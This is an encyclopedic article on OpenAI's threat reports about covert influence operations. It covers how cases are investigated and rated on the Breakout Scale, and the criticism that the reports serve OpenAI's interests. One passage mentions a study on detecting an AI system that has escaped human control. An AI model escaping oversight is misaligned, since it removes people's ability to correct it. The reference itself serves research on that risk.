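# Reception and criticism of Ben Nimmo's OpenAI threat reports

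## What the reports contain and how they judge an operation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published threat reports since February 2024, describing how people misused its products and what it did about them. Some cover hackers, some cover online fraud, and a large share cover influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Meta, which owns Facebook, was already publishing similar reports about its own platforms, and OpenAI considers itself the first AI laboratory to do so.

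Ben Nimmo, the person most closely associated with the series, is an English investigator with no technical training. He studied medieval languages and literature at Cambridge, then reported from the Baltic states for the German news agency Deutsche Presse-Agentur. According to an October 2024 profile in the Sun Journal, a drunk rioter in Estonia smashed his nose in 2007 during protests over the country's Soviet past, after Russian state broadcasters had stoked the tension. Nimmo became a NATO press officer in 2011 and began studying influence operations full time after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. He then led investigations at Graphika, a social media research firm, where in 2019 he exposed and named "Spamouflage", a large and clumsy Chinese network that still appears in OpenAI's case studies.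 Facebook hired him in February 2021 to lead its threat investigations worldwide, and he moved to OpenAI three years later. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a public conversation that October with the CNN anchor Jim Sciutto, lists him as principal investigator on the Intelligence and Investigations team.

According to the Sun Journal, Nimmo was one of only a handful of people at OpenAI who worked full time on threat investigations in October 2024.

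### The series from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI made its first disclosure jointly with Microsoft on 14 February 2024, when the two companies had cut off five hacking groups with ties to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The first report on influence operations came at the end of May and covered two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Nimmo named one of the Russian operations "Bad Grammar" because its operators kept making mistakes, such as posting ChatGPT's refusals to answer as if they were ordinary comments. In October 2024 the company put its total for the year at more than 20 operations and deceptive networks, including four operations that had targeted elections.

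Three reports followed in 2025. Ben Nimmo, Albert Zhang, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley introduced the February report in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The full text, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), described the first Chinese operation that the investigators had seen place long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets. The report of 5 June contained ten case studies (Virtualization Review, 2025), including one on a scheme with links to North Korea that used ChatGPT to write fake résumés for remote jobs. By 7 October, when OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) appeared, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Nimmo, Kimo Bumanglag, Michael Flossman, Hartley, Lotus Ruan, Jack Stubbs and Zhang signed the October report.

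In 2026, OpenAI moved from collections of cases to shorter reports on a single subject. The February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, was still a collection of seven named cases: two Cambodian scams, a likely Chinese attempt to cultivate American officials and policy analysts, and four influence operations. But the page announcing it, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, lists the author only as OpenAI. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two clusters of Chinese accounts, one of which posted about data centres and electricity prices. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published in August, covers the promotion of a self-styled expert community called the International Burke Institute. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation.

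The published totals cover different kinds of activity. The totals of 20 and 40 include scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. The October 2026 total of 30 in two and a half years includes only covert influence operations, as relayed in the news site Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

### How a case study comes together

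Most of the case studies in the two large collections of October 2025 and February 2026 have the same four headings: actor, behavior, completions (what the model produced) and impact. The work behind these case studies follows a fairly regular series of steps.

An investigation starts with a lead. According to the Sun Journal, Nimmo's day typically begins with reports of suspicious activity that his automated tools have gathered overnight. Other leads come from outside OpenAI, such as the one from Meta that led to a Russian operation in Africa. Occasionally, an operation contacts an investigator directly, as when a Cambodian scam ring sent one of its cold-call text messages to an OpenAI investigator.

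The investigators then look for accounts that belong to the same operation. A single prompt is seldom enough to identify one, because propagandists and thieves ask for translations, bits of code and website copy like everyone else. OpenAI calls such requests the "gray zone" and says it judges patterns of behavior across an actor's activity rather than isolated exchanges. Useful signs include the language of the prompts, the hours of activity, and overlaps with security firms' published findings. In one hacking case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account was reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

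An operation from February 2026 that OpenAI named "Fish Food" illustrates the later steps. It involved a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users mostly wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. The main user also had ChatGPT translate a document resembling a price list of services Rybar could offer clients, and edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

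The investigators searched the open web for text the model had generated. One prompt had produced seven tweets, and they found six of them, each on a different X account with no declared connection to Rybar. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since all six tweets came from the same prompt, OpenAI reasoned that the difference in views was probably due to the accounts. The investigators could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to those accounts.

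OpenAI's investigators sometimes find posts that did not come from ChatGPT. A user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish a status report on a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the draft mentioned a hashtag. The investigators found small numbers of posts using the hashtag on several platforms, alongside memes that matched the draft's description. OpenAI's models did not appear to have generated any of this content.

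OpenAI then attributes the operation, usually stating how confident it is about who runs it. The accounts promoting the Burke Institute "very likely" originated in Russia. The people who wrote to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy were "likely" in China, because they prompted in the simplified characters of the mainland (Hong Kong uses traditional ones), kept mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A network posting about the South China Sea was only "potentially" part of a Chinese operation, because it resembled Spamouflage but the investigators found no technical link. In October 2025 OpenAI declined to attribute a group of Korean-speaking malware developers, although their habits were consistent with what the security industry knows of North Korean hackers. An attribution may also name only a type of actor, such as a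 marketing company that produces propaganda alongside its gambling ads.

The last element is impact, which OpenAI judges differently for each kind of abuse. For hacking, it asks whether the model gave the hackers abilities they could not have got elsewhere, and it found no evidence of this in any of the three hacking cases from October 2025. For scams, the main source is often the scammers' own messages. The operators of a fake Indonesian dating service appeared to be working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI said it could not verify those claims. It rates the impact of influence operations on a scale from one to six.

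OpenAI uses "disruption" to mean banning the accounts behind an operation and, where it sees fit, telling partners such as other technology companies or the authorities. It bans the accounts before it publishes its findings.

### The Breakout Scale

The number comes from the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised at Graphika and set out in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It rates an operation by how far its content spread, which an outsider can usually see, rather than by whether it changed anyone's mind, which is very hard to observe. The lower half of the scale depends on whether the content is on one platform or several and whether it has stayed in one community or reached others. Breakout is the moment when content spreads beyond the operation's own accounts to real audiences, other platforms or the press.

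| Category | How far the content spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese cartoons and comments on X about US tariffs, with little or no engagement (June 2026) |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Posts about the South China Sea on X and other sites, where the operation's own accounts often supplied the only replies (October 2025) |
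| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", with its many X and Telegram accounts (February 2026) |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | African news sites running articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who does not seem to exist (February 2026) |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | A Russian hoax about schools in Peru that drew in a Polish member of the European Parliament (October 2026) |
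| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Russian-run Facebook pages summoning rival crowds to an Islamic centre in Houston, where both turned up (2016) |

The Houston protests predate OpenAI's reports and only illustrate the definition. OpenAI's own ratings go no higher than Category 5, which it first used in October 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a political figure's public response set that case apart.

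An operation can get a high rating without reaching a big audience. In early 2026 OpenAI described an operation it called "Trolling Stone", which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina and heckled the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage. Its Facebook posts typically drew single-digit engagement, but OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 4 because some Argentinian news sites had published its articles. OpenAI put another operation, "Fish Food", in Category 3 even though one of its tweets had 150,000 views, because no mainstream outlet had picked up its material.

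OpenAI's wording of the categories also varies slightly between cases. It described Category 3 as "multiple communities on multiple platforms" in February 2026, and as multiple platforms "with some indications of breakout to authentic audiences" in August. OpenAI also examines follower counts. In a case it placed at the low end of Category 2, it discounted an X account with 17,000 followers because the account had tweeted for three days in 2014 and then gone silent until mid-2024, a pattern typical of accounts that have been hijacked and repurposed.

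OpenAI can revise a rating after publishing it. In October 2024 it placed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have arranged partnerships with several British websites. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. A year after the first rating, OpenAI lowered it to Category 2. By then the operation had a YouTube channel with some 255,000 views across 50 videos, but the investigators saw no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the press had cited them.

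### "Evolution, not revolution"

Throughout the series, the reports find that the people OpenAI bans have mostly added AI to methods they already used. Nimmo's phrase for this, *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, became the headline of a Scripps News article on the October 2025 report. On a call with reporters, Nimmo said the team had first described the trend that way a year earlier and that the assessment "still holds true", though "in the world of AI, evolution moves fast". On the same call, his colleague Flossman, who leads threat intelligence engineering, spoke of "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

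Nimmo told Sciutto, in OpenAI's recording, that threat actors "take the workflow and they fit the AI into it". An influence operation still needs fake email addresses to open inauthentic accounts, meaning social media accounts whose stated identity is false, and someone to run them. ChatGPT now writes the posts, in better English than the operators could manage. Scammers work in much the same way. A scam centre that was very probably in Myanmar used the model to write its lures, draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and keep its financial accounts.

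Operators' use of AI did evolve somewhat. Nimmo told Sciutto that the operations he saw in early 2024 used ChatGPT only for text. By the second half of that year, some were also making pictures. "Stop News" was especially prolific and favored cartoons and bright 1930s-style posters that did not look like photographs. When its operators returned in 2025, they asked ChatGPT for video scripts, cut them into two-sentence pieces and requested a video prompt for each piece, apparently to use in another company's model. Operators had also begun to move between AI companies after a ban. One operation that OpenAI banned in 2024 went quiet on social media for about ten weeks, then resumed with text that OpenAI's models had not written. Some months later Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, reported that it had caught and banned the same people.

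## The case for the reports: specific evidence that only the company can see

In June 2024, shortly after OpenAI's first report on influence operations, two online propaganda researchers, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory, welcomed it in *MIT Technology Review*. *Propagandists are using AI too* (Goldstein and DiResta, 2024) argued that such reporting, together with data sharing, should become the norm across the industry. The two researchers also approved of OpenAI's decision to put its assessment of impact up front. Most of the campaigns had reached hardly anyone, and they thought that hyping them in an election year could persuade voters that there was a troll behind every post and so damage trust in elections.

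Goldstein and DiResta also wanted more than OpenAI had given them. The first report contained high-level summaries and selected examples, and outsiders can learn only a limited amount from a company's description of an operation it has already removed. Before Elon Musk bought it, Twitter regularly released sets of posts from inauthentic accounts linked to governments. Meta gave researchers material from networks it had taken down. Goldstein and DiResta hoped OpenAI would move in the same direction, so that others could confirm or refute its claims.

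When Nimmo went to brief national security and intelligence officials in Washington that June, he found that they had printed out the report, highlighted the key findings and added tabs. This account appears in the Sun Journal profile, a reprint from the Washington Post, and probably comes from Nimmo or from Katrina Mulligan, the former Pentagon official who leads OpenAI's national security policy and went with him. The profile also states that researchers considered the reports essential because other companies, especially X, were pulling back from countering disinformation. But it names none of those researchers, and the one academic it quotes, Darren Linvill of Clemson University, thought OpenAI had an incentive to play down the impact.

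Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, made a similar case under her own name in September 2026. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, she wrote that AI laboratories have "unique insight" into activity that social media platforms and governments may not see. Brandt, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wants the laboratories to publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies have, partly because academics and journalists could use them as leads.

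The favourable view from corporate security is more grudging. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, which covers Anthropic's disclosures as well as OpenAI's, states flatly that "it is marketing". A lack of trust keeps many businesses from buying AI, and a report on a banned hacker tells them that the company noticed the abuse and stopped it. But Forrester, a firm that advises businesses on technology, also argues that the reports contain evidence "we wouldn't have otherwise", since only the developer of a model can see how attackers use it. Security teams that dismiss it all as hype will miss things they could have used. (Forrester also recommends the reports to security chiefs as ammunition for getting a bigger budget, so OpenAI is not the only party with an interest in them.)

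These arguments depend on how much the company sees and how much of that others can check. Both vary considerably, even within a single case.

### "Cyber special operations"

OpenAI's February 2026 case about the user with ties to Chinese law enforcement began with a single ChatGPT account. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister and had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The six-part plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts in the names of invented foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report covering five of the six parts. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its model.

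The user also had ChatGPT edit other status reports, which described a much larger effort called "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in the user's province alone, thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics. According to the reports, operators in one episode posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. In another, they reportedly forged US county court documents to try to get a social media platform to take something down.

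The investigators then searched the open web for traces of this activity. The Takaichi hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", had been on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv since late October. A more idiomatic version appeared in November. One YouTube channel had used both versions under the same video, which suggested to OpenAI that the same operators had corrected their Japanese. None of the channel's videos had more than four views.

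Some of the older claims matched too. One prompt described a website, the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. In May 2024, OpenAI had tied a site with the same phrase as its logo to Spamouflage. Another prompt described a hoax about the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such a hoax in October 2023. This is perhaps the best corroboration in the case, because the journalists had no access to ChatGPT and were writing more than two years earlier. It is not quite conclusive, since an official could have claimed credit for a hoax that was already public.

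Anyone can repeat this part of the work. For instance, OpenAI used a free online tool that gives the creation dates of Bluesky accounts to show that five accounts impersonating the dissident Hui Bo all dated from 5 December 2024. But outsiders cannot see the prompts or check the staff numbers or the story about the immigration officials, and OpenAI does not explain how it tied the user to law enforcement. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot "prove or disprove" all of the user's claims either. People who write status reports for their superiors may well exaggerate, although this user was fairly frank in one report, writing that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

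OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese users who asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, the dissident known as "Teacher Li", whom the first user had also described harassing. That fits the earlier account, but this evidence also comes from OpenAI.

### The International Burke Institute

Others took up the August 2026 case almost immediately. OpenAI saw ChatGPT users who wrote in Russian, connected through VPNs and asked for social media comments, mostly in English, with any sign of a Russian author removed. The comments promoted the International Burke Institute and its "sovereignty index", which claims to measure how independent each country is and favours Russia. One user also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"). Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

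However, much of the case against the institute came from its public website. The investigators sampled 36 articles and found that 34 were copies. An article on migration governance by three authors at the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the text had probably gone through a translation program.

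Journalists could test these claims by contacting the people named and searching a web archive. For his Fortune article *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reached one of the listed experts, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, who said she had no connection with the institute. Two others on the list had died before the institute was founded. Quiroz-Gutierrez also found that, after OpenAI published, the website replaced the food scientist's name with that of one of the real authors. He searched archived copies of the site and found nothing published before October 2025, whereas OpenAI dates the earliest articles in its sample to September. The site may have backdated some of them, or the archive may have missed a few weeks.

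The list of people whose names were used without their knowledge kept growing. Brandt found at least three current or former experts from her own think tank on it, none of whom had ever heard of the institute. In October, Josef Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026), an investigation for the Czech site Investigace.cz, added a vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno. Šlerka also reported that the index and several of the institute's studies had appeared in reputable media and academic texts. That is a wider reach than OpenAI described in August, when it put the operation at the lower end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, one category below mainstream coverage.

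According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), its investigators found the network on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI, and removed 24 accounts and pages. On Instagram, they found invented analysts and former government employees, who also appeared in AI-generated videos speaking to the camera. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertising, some of it in Guatemalan quetzales, and had uploaded papers by fictitious authors to genuine academic hosting sites. Meta, too, found links to people in Russia.

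In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the institute "strongly rejects" the description of it as a fake think tank with ties to foreign information operations. It also argued, in a passage quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, that other people's use of its publications does not prove any coordination with them. Brandt pointed out that the statement was unsigned and that the institute had not addressed UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

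The point about coordination still has some merit. OpenAI saw people in Russia promoting the institute, but that doesn't show that they ran it. The company's models had not written the website, and it could not determine how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. Outsiders have confirmed, with little doubt, that the institute used scholars' names without permission, but the evidence that Russians were behind it is mostly in the prompts and Meta's account records, which outsiders cannot see.

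### Sharing with companies, governments and researchers

When OpenAI passes information to a social media company, that company can check details that OpenAI cannot see, such as who administers a page and who pays for its advertisements. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes an earlier case in Ghana, in which OpenAI shared information about "a small portion" of a network built around a fictitious youth movement, Empowering Ghana. Meta's investigators then found 42 Facebook accounts, one page and 33 Instagram accounts, along with links to DigitSol, a marketing firm from the United Arab Emirates with an office in Ghana. They removed the network before the country's election in December 2024. The Instagram accounts had about 880,000 followers, but most were outside Ghana, so Meta suspected that the operators had faked the accounts' popularity.

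Meta also acted against "No Bell", a Russian operation in sub-Saharan Africa that OpenAI described in February 2026. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reported that Meta took down 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages, and that some of the operation's articles had appeared on MSN, Microsoft's news portal. OpenAI said it had shared both of its October 2026 cases with "the relevant authorities", according to Bot Mutiny.

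OpenAI has shared less with independent researchers. Meta publishes lists of what it calls threat indicators, such as the web domains an operation used, on GitHub, where anyone can use them to look for related activity. OpenAI does not appear to have created anything similar for its influence operations, or to have given researchers the access that Goldstein and DiResta asked for in 2024. Its later reports are much more detailed than the first, but the detail still consists of examples that OpenAI has picked. In the Burke Institute case, it published screenshots and links to some of the articles, but not a full list of the 36 it had sampled or of the social media accounts it had identified.

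The comparison with Twitter is a little unfair, because tweets were already public when Twitter archived them, while conversations with ChatGPT are private. Sharing those conversations, even with academics, would raise obvious privacy problems. But the posts that OpenAI matches to its models' output are already public, and a list of them would let researchers check the matches and look for accounts that OpenAI had missed.

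### How representative the cases are

Better access would make it easier to verify the operations that OpenAI describes, but it would not show how typical they are. The investigators can only report on people who used OpenAI's models and got caught. Mulligan told the Washington Post in 2024 that the team had to start with adversaries who made dumb mistakes before it could hope to catch the sophisticated ones.

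The most capable propagandists may avoid ChatGPT altogether. The newsletter TechLetters, in *AI propaganda factories*, argues that commercial models are a poor choice for a long campaign because the provider can detect the activity and shut it down. Its author expects serious operators to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used, and so does not expect them to appear in periodic threat reports. This reasoning about what a sensible operator would do does not establish how many have done it.

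The "cyber special operations" case offers some support, though. In one monthly report, the Chinese user claimed that teams in the province had experimented on their own machines with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The company learned of the Takaichi campaign, which apparently ran without its models, because someone involved had asked ChatGPT for help with the plan and then with the paperwork.

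## The charge that the reports serve OpenAI's interests

On 5 June 2025, NPR reported that OpenAI had taken down covert operations tied to China and other countries. The story's only sources were Nimmo and OpenAI's threat reports. Weeks later, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, set out four objections to the story in *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a post in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter.

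Bender argued that such coverage helps OpenAI's lobbying. American AI companies often warn the government that regulation would make it harder for them to compete with China, and a story about one of them catching Chinese propagandists makes the warning more persuasive. OpenAI itself connects the reports to policy. Near the top of the June 2025 report, which NPR was covering, it refers readers to its submission on the US AI Action Plan, and in its February 2025 announcement it cites its Economic Blueprint in the same way. On its website, OpenAI filed the first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), under "Security". It filed the June and August 2026 reports under "Global Affairs" and the October report under "Safety".

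Bender also called the framing Sinophobic, arguing that it makes an enemy of China and by extension of all Chinese people. This criticism is less convincing, at least for the later reports, because many of the people harassed by the Chinese operators are Chinese dissidents, and publicising the harassment is hardly hostile to them.

Another objection was that OpenAI appears as the defender when its own product wrote the propaganda. Bender expected the company to reply that its technology is neutral, or that someone else, such as DeepSeek, would supply it anyway. She answered that chatbots have few legitimate uses and that OpenAI had pushed the rest of the industry into building them. Many people who use ChatGPT at work would dispute her claim about legitimate uses. She also made the more specific complaint that OpenAI had refused to watermark its text with a hidden, detectable pattern. A watermark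 that outsiders could read would let researchers identify ChatGPT's output themselves, which only OpenAI can do reliably now. But it would probably help little with the very short comments that operators order in bulk.

Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, made a milder version of this point in 2024. He told GZERO Media in *Generative influence* that no developer could fully eliminate the risk and that it was good to see OpenAI cracking down. But he found it "amusing" that the company and its chief executive would "hand-wave" about misuse in elections while rapidly building the technology that made it possible.

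Bender also thought that the focus on foreign propaganda minimises other harms, such as fraud and reported cases of ChatGPT worsening mental health crises. Fraud is a poor example, because the June 2025 collection covered it too. The mental health point is better, because threat reports cover people who set out to misuse a product and so leave out harm to ordinary users, however serious.

Bender's remaining objection, about surveillance, is the hardest to answer, because the case for the reports depends on OpenAI's access to users' conversations. OpenAI could describe a Chinese official's paperwork only because it could read what the official had typed into ChatGPT. Bender pointed out that the company can do this without a warrant, and that nothing ensures it acts in the national interest, let alone in the interest of actual people. Many users confide in the chatbot and may not realise that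 they are creating a written record, sometimes about other people. The case studies deal with accounts that OpenAI banned, so they do not show how many innocent users' conversations investigators read in the process.

Nimmo does not appear to have replied in public to either Bender or Sherman.

Professional investigators have a less political reason for caution. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners, including open-source investigators, who work from publicly available information. The study is about how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped human control, so it does not deal with OpenAI's threat reports. But the interviewees consistently thought that investigators should treat AI companies as interested parties, because dramatic stories about AI can be good for business. Bollinger and colleagues think the companies'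 safety and transparency disclosures also deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's self-reporting, even when they are technically accurate. Forrester took much the same view of OpenAI's reports, calling them marketing but recommending that people read them anyway.

### Which countries the cases come from

Accurate reports could still serve OpenAI's interests through selective disclosure, publishing some true findings and withholding others to give a misleading overall picture. If OpenAI chose its cases to support its lobbying, Chinese operations ought to dominate. The table counts the cases in six of the reports by apparent origin. It omits the February 2024 disclosure about hackers and the collections of October 2024, February 2025 and October 2025, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

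| Report | China | Russia | Iran | Elsewhere or unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 (Israel) |
| June 2025 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 (Cambodia, the Philippines, a job scheme resembling North Korea's, and the hacking case "ScopeCreep") |
| February 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 (two scams from Cambodia, and "Trolling Stone") |
| June 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
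| Total | 9 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

China accounts for a third of the 27 cases, slightly more than any other country. Its share was four in ten in the June 2025 collection, as OpenAI pointed out in the introduction.

Some of the cases fit the charge badly. One of the five operations in the first report belonged to STOIC, an Israeli company. If OpenAI were trying to flatter Washington, it would be unlikely to start by exposing a firm from a close American ally. According to GZERO Media, STOIC generated pro-Israel articles and comments about the war in Gaza, and tried to influence India's elections with comments against the governing BJP and in favour of the opposition Congress party.

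The Philippine case, "High Five", is similarly awkward. OpenAI connected it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company that used ChatGPT to praise President Marcos and criticise Vice-President Sara Duterte. The company produced thousands of comments, typically up to ten words long, for Facebook and for five TikTok channels it ran. Chinese operations in later reports target Marcos. OpenAI could have left High Five out if it had wanted a simple story about China bullying its neighbours.

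Still, OpenAI did not name an American company, party or agency as the operator in any of the 27 cases. Such operations have existed: in September 2026, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalled that her former employer, the Stanford Internet Observatory, had investigated covert campaigns by contractors linked to the Pentagon. The shorter reports since June 2026 also look more like what Bender described, because all five of their operations came from China, Russia or Iran. But five is a small number, and all three countries ran influence operations long before ChatGPT existed.

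A tally of published cases cannot show what OpenAI withheld. American operators could be absent because the investigators found none, because they found some and banned them quietly, or because they looked harder elsewhere. An outsider would need a list of everything the team had investigated, published or not, to tell which explanation is right.

### The data centre report of June 2026

The most serious dispute about OpenAI's motives began on 10 June 2026, when it published a report on Chinese accounts that had been posting against American data centres. OpenAI needs many data centres. In September 2025 it had announced five new complexes across the United States with Oracle and SoftBank, part of a project that Fortune (2025) put at hundreds of billions of dollars. By August 2026 it was reportedly close to a $500 billion deal in Ohio (Fortune, 2026), and New York had just imposed a one-year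 moratorium on building some AI data centres.

The argument about Chinese influence had begun before OpenAI published its report. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of the local opposition to data centres. The investor Kevin O'Leary, a backer of a giant data centre in Utah, claimed to have found two "cells" there working for the Chinese government. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the two groups, a consultancy for Democratic candidates and a nonprofit with revenue of about $200,000 a year, told NPR reporters that the claim was untrue. House Republicans had asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. Five days before OpenAI published, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) quoted Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA as saying that corporations always point to "outside agitators"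 when they want to dodge criticism.

OpenAI named its main case "Data Center Bandwagon". The users prompted in Chinese and posed as Americans, and OpenAI thought they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. They asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which power plants bid to be available when demand is high. In the cartoons, data centres were to blame for the rising prices and ordinary households were paying. Accounts on X posted them with links to genuine news stories and hashtags that, oddly, included #datacentersuccess. OpenAI objected to the users' false identities, but it described the underlying debate as legitimate and did not call the claims about electricity prices false.

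In the other case, "Tech and Tariffs", users asked for cartoons about American trade policy that showed President Trump and left out Xi Jinping. Some of the X accounts that posted this material were in contact with others that targeted OpenAI itself, claiming, falsely according to OpenAI, that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. ChatGPT had not written those posts. OpenAI linked the two sets of accounts because one reposted the other on X and both quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, but it comes from the company that was targeted.

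According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company rated the campaigns' impact 1 and 2 on the Breakout Scale, but the published report contains only one rating, Category 1 for "Tech and Tariffs". OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) repeats that rating. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the separate page for the data centre case, has no impact section and gives no rating. The 2 may have come from OpenAI's call with reporters, and it would fit a campaign that posted on several platforms without finding an audience. Even so, OpenAI should have published a rating for the case in which it had the most obvious financial interest.

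What it did publish was a statement in the introduction that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity".

### Headlines and readings

Some headlines gave a different impression. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) said in its headline that the accounts fuelled opposition, but its first sentence said only that they had "sought to stir up" opposition. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* attributed to OpenAI a claim it had not made. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) was more careful in its text, stating near the top that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective. By contrast, WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* quoted experts who thought that any foreign interference was simply adding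 to existing tensions.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank in Washington, took the report as a warning. Its *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) urged the government to sanction the contractors behind such operations and the Chinese officials who hire them. Its concern has a precedent in a Chinese network that used fake accounts in 2022 to stir up opposition to a rare earths plant in Texas, and an operation that fails this year may do better next time. But FDD wrote that the operators were working "on behalf of Beijing", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. OpenAI had tied one group to a company with provincial clients and could not establish which institution the other belonged to.

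Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the report a boon for Republicans and "a convenient narrative" for technology companies, since building data centres becomes a patriotic duty if a foreign enemy is behind the opposition. Gizmodo acknowledged that the campaign's reach was minimal, so its complaint was mainly about how others would use the report. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, also expected the report to feed Republican claims about foreign meddling. Gizmodo overstated the case by describing the operators as "state-backed Chinese hackers", when OpenAI had accused them of writing comments and drawing cartoons.

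CyberScoop gave perhaps the fairest account. It noted that OpenAI was "not a neutral party", because it was raising money to build data centres. It also noted that the company had not blamed foreign propaganda for Americans' hostility to data centres.

OpenAI stood to gain from a more alarming finding but reported that the campaign had failed, which weakens the charge somewhat. Its interests show more clearly in how it framed the case. Although hardly anyone saw the campaign's cartoons, OpenAI argued that the case was significant because Chinese operators were "testing narratives" against AI infrastructure, which it called "a foundation of US technological leadership."

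Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, reviewed the wider evidence of Chinese influence in August 2026. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, described most of it as a few ineffective bot farms, some negative coverage in Chinese state media and a billionaire's funding of fringe groups. He judged this tiny beside the organic local backlash. One poll found voters evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre nearby, and by May 2026, 71% were opposed. Masley describes himself as having become more pro-market since college, which makes his scepticism harder to dismiss as hostility to data centres.

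Darren Linvill, the Clemson academic who had earlier suspected OpenAI of playing down the impact of operations, also looked for a coordinated Chinese campaign. "We haven't found much," he said, according to WNYC. He could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but he saw no need for it to, because real people were complaining about data centres. In his experience, China cares far more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of their neighbours.

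### Nimmo's reply and the accounts on X

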